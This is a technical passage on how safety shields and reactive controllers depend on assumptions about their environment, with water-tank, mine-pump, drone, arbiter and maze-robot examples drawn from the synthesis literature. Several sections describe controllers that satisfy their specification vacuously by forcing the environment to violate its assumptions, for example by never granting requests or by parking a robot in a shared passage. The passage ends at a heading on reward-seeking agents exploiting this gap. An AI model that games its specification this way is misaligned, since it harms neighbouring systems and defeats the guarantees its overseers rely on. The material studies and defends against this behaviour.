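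With a deadline in the assumption, the opponent can no longer delay the pauses in demand until the tank is empty. Suppose that nobody draws water for at least 20 seconds of every minute. With the valve open, the tank loses at most half a litre per second during the other 40 seconds, or 20 litres in total, and regains at least that much during the pauses, at 1 litre per second or more. This is a safety assumption, because a minute without enough pauses breaks it at a definite time.

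### Keeping a goal reachable

"Infinitely often" assumptions become important once a shield must do more than prevent accidents. A basic shield lets a drone fly into a courtyard it cannot leave if it can stay safe there forever, even though it will never deliver its package. Georgescu and colleagues compute their shields from the winning region of the whole GR(1) game, so the shields block any action after which the environment could keep the agent from its goal forever. These shields keep the goal within reach but do not force the agent to pursue it.

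For the mine, Georgescu and colleagues add the goal that high water must eventually recede. They call the extended specification unrealizable under the original assumptions, because methane could stay forever and keep the pump off. This is true only if high water and methane can occur together. If they can't, there is no methane while the water stays high, so the pump has to run, and after two steps the water is no longer high.

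Suppose we drop the assumption that excludes high water and methane together, and require the pump to run only after high water without methane. Both safety guarantees are then realizable without any assumption, but the goal is not, because the environment can keep the water high and the methane present forever. The environment cannot defeat the goal in a finite number of steps. It must maintain both conditions forever, which an "infinitely often" assumption forbids.

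Georgescu and colleagues assume that, infinitely often, there is no methane for two consecutive steps. Assuming only that methane is absent infinitely often would be too weak, because the environment could still produce methane at every other step. The pump would then never run for two steps in a row, and the model guarantees lower water only after two steps of pumping. Under the stronger assumption, if the water is high during a two-step window without methane, the pump runs in the two steps that follow the readings, and the water is no longer high in the step after that. The winning region then contains every state, whereas without the assumption the agent cannot guarantee the goal from any state.

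The same problem arises wherever an agent may have to try something more than once. In *Realizability Is Not Enough*, Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026) generate supervisors for robots, which are programs that choose the next action when a component such as the camera or the route planner reports success or failure. If the environment can make every attempt fail, no supervisor can guarantee that the robot finishes its task. *Solving Two-Player Games under Progress Assumptions* (2023) notes that fairness assumptions prevent specifications from being unrealizable for such "uninteresting reasons".

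The assumption must be worded carefully, though. If we assume only that, infinitely often, the camera either succeeds or is not in use, the environment can still make every attempt fail if the robot does something else between attempts. The supervisors of Conner and colleagues can include a memory variable that records that the camera has yet to return a result, so that the assumption also covers the steps between attempts.

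"Infinitely often" assumptions also have the practical drawback that no finite record can show that the environment has broken one, since the methane might clear in the next minute. Georgescu and colleagues suggest issuing a warning if no two-step window has occurred for a long time. By contrast, a single reading with both methane and high water refutes the assumption that they never coincide.

### A budget of bad steps

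Many realistic assumptions lie between "never" and "not forever". Suppose the household can draw up to 1.5 litres per second, but the outflow exceeds 1 litre per second in at most ten one-second steps over the whole run. This is a safety assumption, because the eleventh such step violates it, and the environment can always satisfy it by drawing less. We can therefore delete the excluded moves, but whether a move is excluded depends on earlier steps, so the state must include a counter b for the number of steps above 1 litre per second that the environment has left.

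With the valve open and the inflow at its minimum of 1 litre per second, an ordinary step leaves the level unchanged at worst, and a bad step lowers it by half a litre. With the valve closed, an ordinary step lowers the level by up to 1 litre and a bad step by up to 1.5 litres. In either valve position, a bad step therefore lowers the level by an extra half litre, so the agent needs a reserve of b/2 litres above each of the old lower limits. With ten bad steps left, the reserve is 5 litres.

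| Bad steps left | Lowest safe level if the valve is free to change | Closing the valve is safe from | Keeping it closed is safe from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 litres | 9 litres | 7 litres |
| 4 | 3 litres | 6 litres | 4 litres |
| 0 | 1 litre | 4 litres | 2 litres |

For example, if the agent closes the valve at 9 litres and the environment immediately uses three bad steps, the level falls to 4.5 litres. The agent then opens the valve, and the seven remaining bad steps lower the level to exactly 1 litre. The upper limits stay at 93 litres for opening the valve and 97 for keeping it open, because heavy use cannot cause an overflow.

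With this budget, the agent can stay safe from every level between 6 and 99 litres, instead of from none. Even with a budget of 182 bad steps, it could stay safe from 92 to 99 litres. However, the counter enlarges the game from 600 combinations of level and valve state to 6,600. If the game also divides the level into one-litre bands, the opponent can turn each half-litre loss into the loss of a whole band, which doubles the reserve to 10 litres. The shield also needs a flow meter to track how many bad steps are left. Without one, it has to forbid closing the valve whenever the level is below 9 litres.

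A boiler is unlikely to see only ten seconds of heavy use in its lifetime. The owner would rather assume at most ten bad steps at a time, with quiet periods in between. Bloem and colleagues describe such a property, k-resilience. A k-resilient system keeps its guarantees if at most k breaches of a safety assumption occur between breach-free periods long enough for it to recover.

In the worst case, the tank cannot recover. During a quiet period, the opponent can let in 1 litre per second and draw 1 litre per second, so the level never rises. Each burst of ten bad steps drains another 5 litres, so the tank is empty after at most twenty bursts. If the household draws at most 0.9 litres per second in quiet periods, the tank gains at least 0.1 litres per second while the valve is open. A quiet period of 50 seconds then restores the full reserve, and the agent can withstand any number of bursts.

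## Which is the weakest assumption that makes a shield possible?

In the examples so far, people who knew the tank or the mine supplied the assumptions. An algorithm can also derive an assumption from the game that the agent loses. The goal is usually to find a weak assumption, because it holds in more environments and the shield's guarantee therefore covers more of them. But "weakest" can mean several things, and an assumption that is minimal in one sense can be absurd in practice.

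### Counterstrategies

If the agent cannot win a game, the environment has a counterstrategy, a single strategy that defeats every agent strategy. In a safety game, the environment keeps moving to states that the backward computation marked as lost in earlier and earlier rounds, until the accident happens. The steady heavy use that emptied the water tank was such a counterstrategy.

Chatterjee and colleagues met a less obvious case while specifying hardware. An arbiter reads two inputs, request and cancel, and controls one output, grant. It has two guarantees to keep:

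- Always, if there is a request, a grant follows eventually, in the next step or later.
- Always, if there is a cancel or a grant, there is no grant in the next step.

The environment wins by sending a request and cancelling at every step. The arbiter can then grant nothing without breaking its rule, so the request stays open forever. Since answering requests is a liveness property, the example concerns shields that keep a goal reachable, not only those that prevent accidents.

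Chatterjee and colleagues compare several assumptions that might repair the specification:

| Assumption | Enough? | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| There is never a cancel | yes | The arbiter can ignore the cancel signal altogether |
| Infinitely often, there is no cancel | yes | Cancels have to pause even if nobody has requested anything |
| After every request, cancel is off at some point, counting the step of the request itself | no | |
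| After every request, cancel is off at some point, counting from the next step | yes | Cancels have to pause even if the arbiter has already answered |
| After every request, cancel is off or a grant is on at some point, counting from the next step | yes | |

The assumption in the third row fails because the arbiter sets its output before it sees the inputs of the same step. Suppose the environment requests without cancelling in step 0. If the arbiter grants in step 1, the environment requests again in step 1, still without cancelling, and then cancels in every later step. The arbiter can't grant in step 2 because it granted in step 1, and it can't grant later because of the cancels. If the arbiter doesn't grant in step 1, the environment starts cancelling at once and the original request stays open. In both cases the environment satisfies the assumption, because it never requests and cancels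 in the same step.

Moving the count by one step therefore decides whether an arbiter exists. There are also infinitely many sufficient assumptions between the third row and the fourth. An assumption even weaker than the one in the last row lifts every restriction on the environment once the arbiter has granted when it shouldn't have.

### What counts as an acceptable assumption

An assumption is sufficient if the agent can realize "assumption → guarantees". The assumption "false" is sufficient for every specification, so Chatterjee and colleagues, like Aminof and colleagues, also require that the environment can fulfil the assumption whatever the agent does.

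Their remaining condition is that the assumption should not restrict the agent. A simpler arbiter, without a cancel signal, illustrates why this condition is needed. It must grant in the step after every request, and it must never grant in two consecutive steps. It cannot meet both requirements if requests come in consecutive steps, so a natural assumption is that they never do.

This assumption can be weakened to "requests never come in consecutive steps, or at some point a grant comes without a request just before it". More runs satisfy the new assumption, and the environment can still fulfil it. But an arbiter that grants unprompted makes the assumption true by its own action. It must then keep its guarantees even if the environment requests at every step, which is impossible. So the arbiter must never grant unprompted, although the original assumption allowed it to. The weaker assumption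 is therefore worse for a shield, because it makes the shield block a harmless action.

Even among acceptable assumptions, there may be no single weakest one. Chatterjee and colleagues show this with an agent that has one output and two inputs. The agent succeeds if its output stays on until input 1 arrives, or if its output stays off until input 2 arrives. It can keep the output on if it assumes that input 1 will eventually arrive, or keep it off if it assumes that input 2 will.

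A unique weakest assumption would have to allow every run that either of these assumptions allows, which means every run in which input 1 or input 2 arrives. But that is too weak to make a shield possible, because the agent has to set its output in the first step, before it knows which input is coming. The environment can then send only the input that the output doesn't suit, a step later.

### Removing the moves that leave the cooperative region

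Because of these difficulties, Chatterjee and colleagues look for a set of environment moves to delete from the game. They start from the cooperative region C, the set of states from which the agent can stay safe if the environment helps. For a safety game, we can compute it by starting with all safe states, C₀ = S \ U, and discarding those that even cooperation can't save:

Cₖ₊₁ = { s in Cₖ : for some action a, Post(s, a) contains a state in Cₖ }

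The algorithm then has two steps:

1. Compute C by repeating this rule until no more states drop out.
2. For every state s in C and every action a with at least one outcome in C, forbid the outcomes outside C. In the notation used earlier, F(s, a) = Post(s, a) \ C.

If all the outcomes of an action lie outside C, no response by the environment could keep the agent safe. The assumption therefore forbids none of those responses, and the shield has to block the action.

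With these moves deleted, the agent can stay safe from every state in C, because each such state has an action with an outcome in C and the environment may now choose only outcomes in C. From a state outside C, no assumption that the environment can fulfil would help, since an accident is unavoidable whatever the environment does. The new winning region is therefore exactly C, and the new shield blocks only actions that make an accident inevitable.

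Chatterjee and colleagues call a set of forbidden moves non-restrictive if no run that stays safe contains one of them. They prove that the set computed above is the unique smallest non-restrictive set that lets the agent win from every state in C. The computation takes time polynomial in the size of the game. This also holds for specifications with liveness guarantees, where C contains the states from which both players together can satisfy the whole specification.

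Their worked example is the game for the arbiter without a cancel signal. We can build a simplified version with seven states from the two rules, treating the position after each player's move as a separate state:

| State | Who moves | Moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1: no obligation | arbiter | grant → 2, no grant → 3 |
| 2: unprompted grant | environment | no request → 4, request → 7 |
| 3: no grant | environment | no request → 1, request → 6 |
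| 4: must not grant | arbiter | no grant → 3, grant → 7 |
| 5: grant in answer to a request | environment | no request → 4, request → 7 |
| 6: must grant | arbiter | grant → 5, no grant → 7 |
| 7: rule broken | | |

An environment that always sends requests wins from every state. The cooperative region consists of states 1 to 6, because the arbiter can stay safe there if the environment never sends a request. Two environment moves leave this region, from 2 to 7 and from 5 to 7. Deleting both gives the assumption that, as long as the arbiter has kept its own rules, nobody sends a request during a grant.

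A single deletion is enough for the arbiter to win from state 1. Deleting the move from 3 to 6 means nobody sends a request unless there is a grant, so the arbiter wins by never granting. This deletion is restrictive because it rules out requests that the arbiter could have answered. Deleting only the move from 5 to 7 is not restrictive, but state 2 is still lost, so a shield would have to block every unprompted grant. Deleting the larger set assumes more about the environment but gives the agent more freedom.

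Brenguier's *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis* (2016) disputes an earlier theorem in the 2008 paper, which claims a unique minimal set for a single starting state. In Brenguier's counterexample, the agent chooses between two signals, and the environment must answer with the matching one. Assuming that the environment answers signal 1 correctly is enough, and so is assuming this for signal 2, but neither assumption is weaker than the other. The algorithm of Chatterjee and colleagues forbids both wrong answers because it must also protect an agent that has already sent either signal. That suits a shield, which should leave the choice of signal to the agent.

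Deleting moves cannot repair every liveness guarantee. In the example with the cancel signal, no single cancel puts the goal out of reach, because the environment could always stop cancelling later. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore add fairness assumptions of the form "if the game is in this state infinitely often, the environment makes this move infinitely often". They prove that finding a smallest sufficient set of fair moves is NP-hard by encoding 3SAT, a standard logic problem, as a game. In this game, a limit of one fair move per variable forces a choice between "true" and "false" for each variable.

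Their algorithm starts by assuming fairness for every environment move and drops these assumptions one at a time, as long as the rest are sufficient. To test a set, it replaces the environment's choice in the affected states with a random one, because a random choice repeated forever takes every option infinitely often with probability 1. If the goal is to reach certain states infinitely often, each test takes polynomial time. No single assumption can be dropped from the final set, although a different, smaller set may also be sufficient. For the arbiter with the cancel signal, the resulting assumption allows every run in which cancels pause infinitely often, but it is stronger than the weakest assumption they had found by hand.

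### The helpful wind

We can try the algorithm on the drone grid, where gusts carry the drone diagonally towards the building in column 5. If the wind is favourable, the drone can stay safe starting from any of the 16 cells to the left of the building. From 4A, for example, it flies north and meets no gust until it has passed the roof.

In these cells, the wind has 64 moves (16 cells, two actions and two outcomes for each), and the algorithm deletes four of them. Three are the gusts that would push a drone flying north from 4A, 4B or 4C into the building. The fourth is still air when a drone flies east from 4D, which would let it hit the wall at 5D. A gust would instead lift it over the roof to 5E. Since that outcome is safe, the algorithm forbids the still air, so under the computed assumption a gust always lifts a drone that flies at the wall from 4D.

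A shield built on this assumption lets the drone fly east from 4D. If the probability of a gust is 5%, that manoeuvre ends in a crash 95% of the time. It also lets the drone start in 4A and fly north along the wall, which ends in a crash on about one flight in seven. No smaller set of deleted moves would satisfy the theorem, but the number of deleted moves doesn't depend on how likely they are.

A drone owner would rather assume that three gusts never come in a row. Cell 2A would then be safe, because a crash from there requires three consecutive gusts, and the assumption would fail on only about one in 4,000 four-move flights. The algorithm cannot return this assumption, even if the game recorded earlier gusts, because it excludes some safe runs and is therefore restrictive. For example, three gusts in a row carry a drone that starts in 1A to 4D without harm. Because restrictive assumptions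 are banned, the computed assumption applies only at the last moment when the environment could still prevent an accident.

The computed assumption also limits the wind according to the drone's position, although real wind does not respond to where the drone is. Similarly, for the tank with heavy use, the algorithm would let the household drain the water almost to the limit and then require it to stop, although the people using the water cannot see the level.

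To address this problem, Brenguier distinguishes two classes of assumptions. An ensurable assumption is one that the environment can fulfil by reacting to the agent. An input assumption restricts only the sequence of inputs, whatever the agent does. Brenguier gives the example of a program that reads its inputs from a file, which needs an input assumption because the file cannot react to the program's outputs. "Never three gusts in a row" is an input assumption, while "no gust next to the building" is not.

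Brenguier compares assumptions by the runs they allow instead of counting deleted moves, so the result does not depend on how the game is drawn. Each strategy of the agent has a weakest ensurable assumption under which it succeeds. An assumption is optimal if no sufficient ensurable assumption is strictly weaker. A strategy's weakest assumption is optimal exactly when no other strategy dominates that strategy, meaning that no other strategy does at least as well against every environment and better against some. Choosing an optimal assumption is therefore the same as choosing an undominated strategy, which can also serve as a best-effort strategy where the agent cannot win.

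There can be infinitely many weakest assumptions. In one of Brenguier's games, the agent may wait for any number of rounds before making its decisive move, and one of the environment's replies then defeats it. For each n, "the environment does not give this reply if the agent moves after n rounds" is an optimal assumption, and none of these assumptions is weaker than another. An algorithm can compute one optimal ensurable assumption in exponential time, but the choice may be arbitrary.

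Brenguier suggests that users steer the algorithm by supplying either runs that the system should allow or an assumption to weaken. For a protocol that resends lost packets, the user might start with "two packets in a row are never lost". The algorithm can weaken this to "infinitely many packets get through", which still lets the protocol work.

### Learning from counterstrategies

Another family of methods searches for short formulas that an engineer can read and judge. They compute a counterstrategy, generate candidate assumptions that rule it out, add one of them and test whether the specification is now realizable. If it isn't, they repeat with the next counterstrategy. To keep the search manageable, they generate only certain kinds of formula, such as "infinitely often p" or "always, if p, then q in the next step".

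Cavezza, Alrajeh and György (2019), in *Minimal Assumptions Refinement for GR(1) Specifications*, note that assumptions added early in this search can become unnecessary later. Their example adds a second output, "valid", to the arbiter. A "clear" signal, which plays the role of cancel, forces "valid" off at once and forbids a grant in the next step. The arbiter must also infinitely often give a grant while "valid" is on.

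The environment wins by keeping the clear signal on, so the search adds the assumption "infinitely often, there is no clear". The environment still wins by sending a clear whenever "valid" was off in the previous step, so the search adds "always, if 'valid' is off, there is no clear in the next step". This second assumption defeats both counterstrategies by itself, because a clear switches "valid" off and the assumption then forbids a clear in the next step. The first assumption is no longer needed, but a search that only adds assumptions would keep it.

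Cavezza and colleagues record which counterstrategies each assumption rules out. They drop an assumption if others in the set already exclude everything it excludes. They tested this for 24 hours on each of six unrealizable specifications, three for an on-chip communication bus with 2, 4 or 8 devices (AMBA) and three for robots:

| Specification | Solutions without dropping | Most common length | Solutions with dropping | Most common length |
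|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMBA, 2 devices | 84 | 4 | 59 | 2 |
| AMBA, 4 devices | 48 | 4 | 24 | 3 |
| AMBA, 8 devices | 10 | 4 | 0 | – |
| Colour-sorting robot | 28 | 5 | 22 | 1 |
| Self-balancing robot | 896 | 3 | 483 | 2 |
| Humanoid robot | 150 | 3 | 36 | 1 |

A solution's length is the number of assumptions it adds. Dropping assumptions gave shorter solutions but fewer of them, and none for the largest bus. A hybrid search that keeps both the full and the reduced sets in its queue found three solutions for that bus, one of which made all ten solutions from the ordinary search redundant.

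A short assumption can still be a strong one. For the bus with four devices, one solution is the single formula "always, if the bus is not ready, it is ready in the next step". It replaces sets of three or more assumptions, but it excludes any delay longer than one step. An engineer has to judge whether real devices are that fast, because the search can't determine it.

Engineers can also prune a specification that is already realizable by removing assumptions one at a time and checking that it stays realizable. For the mine pump's two safety guarantees, they could drop the assumption that pumping lowers the water. But an assumption that is unnecessary for realizability can still be useful to a shield. The water tank has a safe strategy whether the household draws at most 1 litre per second or at most half a litre. Realizability therefore doesn't require the tighter limit, but without it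 the shield forbids closing the valve at levels between 2.5 and 4 litres. Before removing an assumption, a shield designer should check which actions the shield would start to block.

### Keeping every way of cooperating

An assumption can also be too narrow because it requires the environment to help in one particular way when other ways would also work. In *Computing Adequately Permissive Assumptions for Synthesis*, Anand, Mallik and colleagues (2023) require an assumption to allow every run that satisfies the agent's specification. They call such an assumption adequately permissive if it is also sufficient and the environment can fulfil it whatever the agent does. In exchange, they give up minimality.

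For safety games, their method forbids exactly the moves that leave the cooperative region, so it would return the same helpful wind for the drone. It improves on the 2008 paper when the goals are liveness goals. Suppose the environment can take the agent to its goal by either of two moves. Fairness for single moves, as in the 2008 paper, may require both moves infinitely often, whereas Anand and colleagues require only that at least one occurs infinitely often. They can also assume that the environment makes a harmful move only finitely often, which fairness for single moves cannot express. This freedom is especially useful if the environment is another component with its own goals, because a needlessly narrow assumption could make those goals unattainable.

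Dropping the demand for a smallest set also makes the computation easier. For a game with n states, it takes on the order of n⁴ steps, even for the most general specifications Anand and colleagues consider. They compared their tool, SImPA, with GIST, a tool based on the 2008 approach, on 230 games from a synthesis competition. They had to reimplement GIST because the original was no longer available. SImPA was faster on every game and took 65 seconds on average, compared with 1,079 for GIST. GIST exceeded the one-hour limit on 59 games and failed to find a sufficient assumption for another 20. For an arbiter that shares a resource between two clients, SImPA took 0.01 seconds and GIST 6.44, and SImPA found a less restrictive assumption.

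### A condition for every action

All these methods add one assumption to the whole specification before anyone knows which environment the agent will meet. *Synthesis of Universal Safety Controllers* (Finkbeiner, Metzger and colleagues, 2025) instead attaches a separate condition to each action. It divides the environment into a "plant", for which a model will be available later, and a remainder that stays adversarial. The method computes a universal controller from the safety specification alone. For each action in each state of the specification, this controller lists the set of plants with which the action is safe. The paper calls this set a prophecy because it concerns the plant's future behaviour.

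An action's prophecy is the set of plants for which some controller can start with that action and then satisfy the specification forever, whatever the rest of the environment does. Once the plant's model is available, a program checks it against the prophecies and keeps only the actions whose prophecies contain the plant. Finkbeiner and colleagues prove that if the plant allows a correct controller, every controller chosen this way satisfies the specification, and the method excludes no correct controller.

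In Brenguier's game with the two signals, the universal controller attaches the condition "the plant answers signal 1 correctly" to signal 1 and the corresponding condition to signal 2. The plant's model determines which assumption holds, so nobody has to choose between them in advance. In the water tank, the condition for closing the valve at 3 litres is that the household draws no more than 2 litres in the next three seconds and that a safe strategy exists afterwards. A frugal household meets this condition, unlike the household in the original model.

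The exact conditions can be large. Finkbeiner and colleagues represent them as tree automata, finite machines that accept or reject the whole tree of a plant's possible behaviours. The total computing time is doubly exponential in the length of the specification but linear in the size of the plant.

In their experiments, a robot had to avoid walls and a second, uncontrolled robot on grids of increasing size. Their tool, UNICON, scaled well to larger grids, while standard synthesis soon became too slow to use. UNICON's advantage was largest when the specification concerned only the first three steps, since the conditions then needed only three steps of lookahead. On 68 competition benchmarks with small plants, the two methods took about the same time.

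A follow-up paper, *Universal Safety Controllers with Learned Prophecies* (Finkbeiner, Metzger and colleagues, 2025), replaces the exact conditions with short formulas learned from example plants. The program collects situations in which an action was safe and situations in which it was not, and searches for a formula that separates them. In one example, a controller assigns tasks to two processors and must never give a task to a busy one. The program learns the condition "processor 1 is not busy" for assigning a task to processor 1, and the corresponding condition for processor 2, whereas the exact automaton is hard to interpret.

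The learned formulas were also faster to use. For the robot, the program learned from a single two-by-two grid, and on larger grids it was more than ten times as fast as both UNICON and standard synthesis. On a task where the controller must grant or cancel each request within three steps, it was up to eight times as fast as standard synthesis.

However, a learned condition may be wrong for a plant unlike the examples. Finkbeiner and colleagues show this with processors that send the "busy" signal only once they are overloaded. The learned controller treats the missing signal as permission and assigns tasks to processors that are already working. Their method therefore checks each new controller against the plant's model before use. Here the check fails, and the program learns a new condition that permits an assignment only if any overload in the next step would have to come from the other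 processor.

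## What goes wrong when a shield assumes too much?

A shield's proof covers only environments that satisfy its assumptions. An assumption may be false, so that the environment behaves in ways the designer had ruled out. The agent may also make it impossible for the environment to satisfy an assumption that it would otherwise have satisfied. In both cases, the run can count as a success for the agent under the shield's logic even if it ends in an accident.

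### When the assumption is false

The game that Alshiekh and colleagues solve combines two automata, finite machines that read the run step by step. One tracks the specification and enters an error state at the first violation. The other tracks the abstraction and leaves its set of permitted states as soon as the environment does something the abstraction excludes. A state of the game is a pair (q, m), where q belongs to the first automaton and m to the second. The pair is safe for the agent if

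q is not an error state, or m is not a permitted state of the abstraction.

Alshiekh and colleagues merge all pairs of the second kind into a single "paradise state", in which the agent has won for good.

This scoring is logically right. If leaving the abstraction counted as a loss for the agent, the opponent could leave on the first move and win from every state, so no assumption could make a shield possible.

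When the environment turns out to be more dangerous than the model assumed, the safety proof no longer applies, but the shield keeps running. It enters the paradise state, which counts as winning. Every action from there leads back to the same state, so the shield allows every action for the rest of the run and no longer provides any protection.

Suppose a household draws 1.2 litres per second from the water tank, although the model allows at most 1. The shield lets the agent close the valve at 4.5 litres, and the level falls to 3.3 litres, then 2.1, then 0.9. The game records only one-litre bands and permits a drop of one band per second, so the first two drops appear consistent with the model. In the third second, the level drops by two bands and falls below the limit of 1 litre. This is the first evidence that the assumption is false, and it arrives at the same time as the accident. The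 game still scores the run as won. If the household instead draws 2 litres per second from a half-full tank, the evidence appears immediately, but the shield then lets the agent leave the valve closed until the tank is empty.

The protection can also lapse for a shorter time. The shield that Georgescu and colleagues compute for the mine pump enforces the rule "if the state is in the winning region and the environment follows its transition rules, the agent follows its own". When methane and high water occur together, the condition is false, so the agent may run the pump in methane. The rule constrains the agent again only after one of the two has cleared. Georgescu and colleagues therefore pause the agent in such cases and repair the specification.

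### When the agent makes the environment break it

In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, Bloem and colleagues compare a synthesized system to a football coach who promises the team's owners a win if no player gets injured. The coach can keep this promise by working hard, or by injuring a player shortly before the end of a match the team is losing.

Their formal example has one input, request, and one output, grant. The environment is supposed to satisfy two assumptions:

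- Infinitely often, there is a request.
- After every request, there is no further request until a grant has come.

The system has one guarantee to keep:

- Always, if there is a request, there is a grant in the next step.

The obvious way to satisfy "assumptions → guarantee" is to grant every request, but a system that never grants anything also satisfies it. Suppose the environment sends a request in step 0 and gets no grant in step 1, so the guarantee fails. If the environment then sends another request, it breaks the second assumption. If it waits for a grant before sending another, it waits forever and breaks the first. An environment that never sends a request also breaks the first assumption. The assumptions therefore fail on every run of this system, so the implication is always true.

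This environment would have kept both assumptions if the system had granted its requests, so the system caused the violation. Bloem and colleagues note that the system's behaviour may be acceptable if the environment is an enemy. It is harmful if the environment is the rest of a larger system, because the component then causes failures in its neighbours and still counts as correct.

### Four goals

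Bloem and colleagues list four things that a good system should do:

- **Be correct:** keep the guarantees if the environment keeps the assumptions.
- **Don't be lazy:** keep the guarantees as well as possible in as many situations as possible, even if the assumptions fail.
- **Never give up:** if no strategy can enforce the guarantees against every environment, try to keep them when the environment permits it.
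- **Cooperate:** where possible, allow or help the environment to keep the assumptions.

They express the differences as payoffs. Only the order of the numbers within a column matters:

| Outcome | Plain implication | Rewarding the guarantees | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions and guarantees hold | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Assumptions fail, guarantees hold | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Assumptions hold, guarantees fail | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
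| Both fail | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The plain implication meets only the first goal. It doesn't require the system to keep its guarantees once the assumptions have failed. Bloem and colleagues imagine an air traffic control system designed on the assumption that fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If 100 arrive, the system may stop serving all of them, although it could have served them a little more slowly. The implication can also cause synthesis to fail. The same system might handle far more than 100 planes unless they all declare an emergency together, but because that could happen, the algorithm returns "unrealizable" and produces nothing. The request example shows that the implication also doesn't make a system cooperate.

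The middle column removes the incentive to be lazy. It also fixes the request example, because granting scores 2 and refusing scores 1. But a system that cannot keep its guarantees still scores higher if the assumptions also fail. The last column reverses this by ranking failure of both below failure of the guarantees alone.

A payoff table doesn't provide an algorithm, though. Full cooperation, for example, would mean synthesizing the system and its environment together, so the system's guarantee would cover only that environment. Bloem and colleagues compared eleven approaches in 2014 and found none that met all four goals.

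### The stricter reading

Most GR(1) tools already partly fix this problem, because the system loses if it breaks a safety guarantee before the environment breaks a safety assumption. In the request example, a system that doesn't grant a request breaks its guarantee in step 1 and loses, so it has to grant every request.

Bloem and colleagues then change the guarantee so that a grant must follow every request eventually, instead of in the next step. A system that never grants wins again, even under the stricter reading. No finite run violates the new guarantee, so the system never breaks its rule before the environment breaks its own.

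A specification that is realizable under the plain implication can be unrealizable under the stricter reading. *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (Ehlers and Raman, 2014) uses this difference to test where the mistake in a specification lies. In its example, an output r has to track whether an input p has been true in an odd or even number of steps. The environment may switch on a signal q only while r is true, and must switch it on at least once in every two steps. If the system falsely keeps r off for two steps, the environment cannot meet both conditions. Under the plain implication, the system then satisfies the specification whatever else it demands. So if an engineer adds a demand that is too hard, the specification should become unrealizable under the stricter reading only. If it is unrealizable under both, the mistake is elsewhere, such as a typo that replaced q with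 p in an assumption.

### Leaving the environment a way to comply

*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) addresses the case that the stricter reading misses. In its example, a robot moves through a maze with three columns and two rows, and must visit the upper left and lower right corners infinitely often. Walls separate the upper and lower cells in the left and right columns, so the only passage between the rows is in the middle column. A second robot shares the maze as a moving obstacle, and neither can enter a cell that the other occupies. The paper assumes that the obstacle visits the lower left and upper right corners infinitely often, so it must repeatedly clear the passage.

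The robot can succeed by taking turns. It waits until the obstacle has gone up, moves into the lower middle cell, waits until the obstacle has reached its corner, and then continues to the upper left. The standard GR(1) tool, slugs, returned a different strategy, in which the robot drives to the lower left corner once the obstacle has gone up and stays there forever. The obstacle can then no longer reach that corner, so the assumption fails and the robot wins without visiting either of its goals again. If the obstacle delays at the start, the robot parks in the passage instead.

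Majumdar and colleagues rule this out with a condition they call non-conflictingness. Let R be the set of runs that a strategy allows and A the set of runs that satisfy the "infinitely often" assumptions. Write pfx(X) for the set of finite beginnings of runs in X. The condition is

pfx(R) = pfx(R ∩ A)

The condition requires that, however far a run has gone, the environment can still continue it in a way that fulfils its assumptions. The parked robot fails this condition because no continuation takes the obstacle to the lower left corner. A system that never grants a request also fails it, even if it only has to grant eventually, because after the first request the environment cannot keep sending requests without breaking its other rule.

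No extra formula in the specification could replace this condition, because a formula is evaluated on each run separately. A run in which the obstacle never reaches its corner is acceptable if the obstacle had an open path and did not take it, but unacceptable if the robot was blocking the way.

The usual GR(1) algorithm nests three computations inside one another, each repeated until its result stops changing. Majumdar and colleagues add a fourth. Where the usual algorithm accepts a state because the agent can keep the environment from its goal, theirs also requires that some path towards the agent's own goal stays open. To prove non-conflictingness, they need every run that meets the agent's goals to meet the environment's too. If a specification lacks this property, they add the missing environment goals to the agent's list. The number of steps still grows as m × n × N², as for ordinary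 GR(1) synthesis, but the strategies in their experiments were larger and took longer to compute:

| Maze (columns × rows) | Goals per player | Usual algorithm | Non-conflicting algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 2 | 10 states, under 1 s | 46 states, under 1 s |
| 3 × 10 | 10 | 34 states, under 1 s | 1,401 states, 8 s |
| 3 × 20 | 20 | 64 states, 21 s | 5,799 states, 201 s |
| 25 × 2 | 2 | 94 states, under 1 s | 2,144 states, 4 s |
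| 63 × 2 | 2 | 397 states, under 1 s | 14,259 states, 32 s |

In this table, every strategy from the usual algorithm won by blocking the obstacle. That explains much of the difference in size, since blocking takes less planning than sharing a passage. When Majumdar and colleagues let the obstacle jump over the robot, so blocking no longer worked, the usual algorithm needed 3,926 states and 37 seconds for the maze with 20 rows, while their algorithm needed 6,000 states and 163 seconds.

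The non-conflicting condition guarantees that the environment has some way to comply, but the environment may not be able to use it. Suppose the obstacle has to recharge in the lower left corner before it can go to the upper right. A robot waiting in the lower middle cell then blocks its path. The model leaves out the obstacle's battery, so the robot's strategy still counts as non-conflicting.

Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert (2024), in *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications*, also synthesize systems that never prevent the environment from satisfying an assumption, even when they could win by doing so.

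### Checking the assumption itself

Instead of changing the synthesis algorithm, a designer can change the assumption so that the system cannot exploit it by forcing the environment to violate it. To test an assumption, a program treats the environment as the player to synthesize and checks whether it can fulfil the assumption whatever the system does. Chatterjee and colleagues and Aminof and colleagues require the same of acceptable assumptions.

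The request example fails the test because a system that never grants prevents the environment from satisfying both assumptions. We can repair it by replacing "infinitely often, there is a request" with "infinitely often, there is a request or an earlier request is still unanswered". The environment can now satisfy both assumptions by sending one request and waiting. A system that never grants then violates its guarantee while the assumptions hold, so it loses under the plain implication too.

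Bloem and colleagues consider the test rather strict, since a specification can fail it even if the synthesized system never exploits the weakness. To locate the weakness more precisely, Ehlers and Raman add an impossible guarantee, "infinitely often false", and recompute the winning region. From any position that is still winning, the system can force a violation of the assumptions.

Ehlers and Raman analyze an example in which two robots share a workspace. They assume that if the robots are next to each other and the first doesn't move, the second will eventually move away. But from some positions, the first robot can trap the second in the top row, where it cannot move away. Ehlers and Raman change the assumption so that it also counts as satisfied whenever the second robot is in the top row. The specification remains realizable, and their analysis finds no more positions from which the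 system can force a violation of the assumption.

Maoz and Ringert, in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, call a specification well-separated if the system cannot force the environment to violate the specification's assumptions. They examined 79 specifications and found that a lack of well-separation was common. Their tool reports a smallest set of assumptions that causes the problem, so engineers know where to start fixing the specification.

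### What a reward-seeking agent does with the gap

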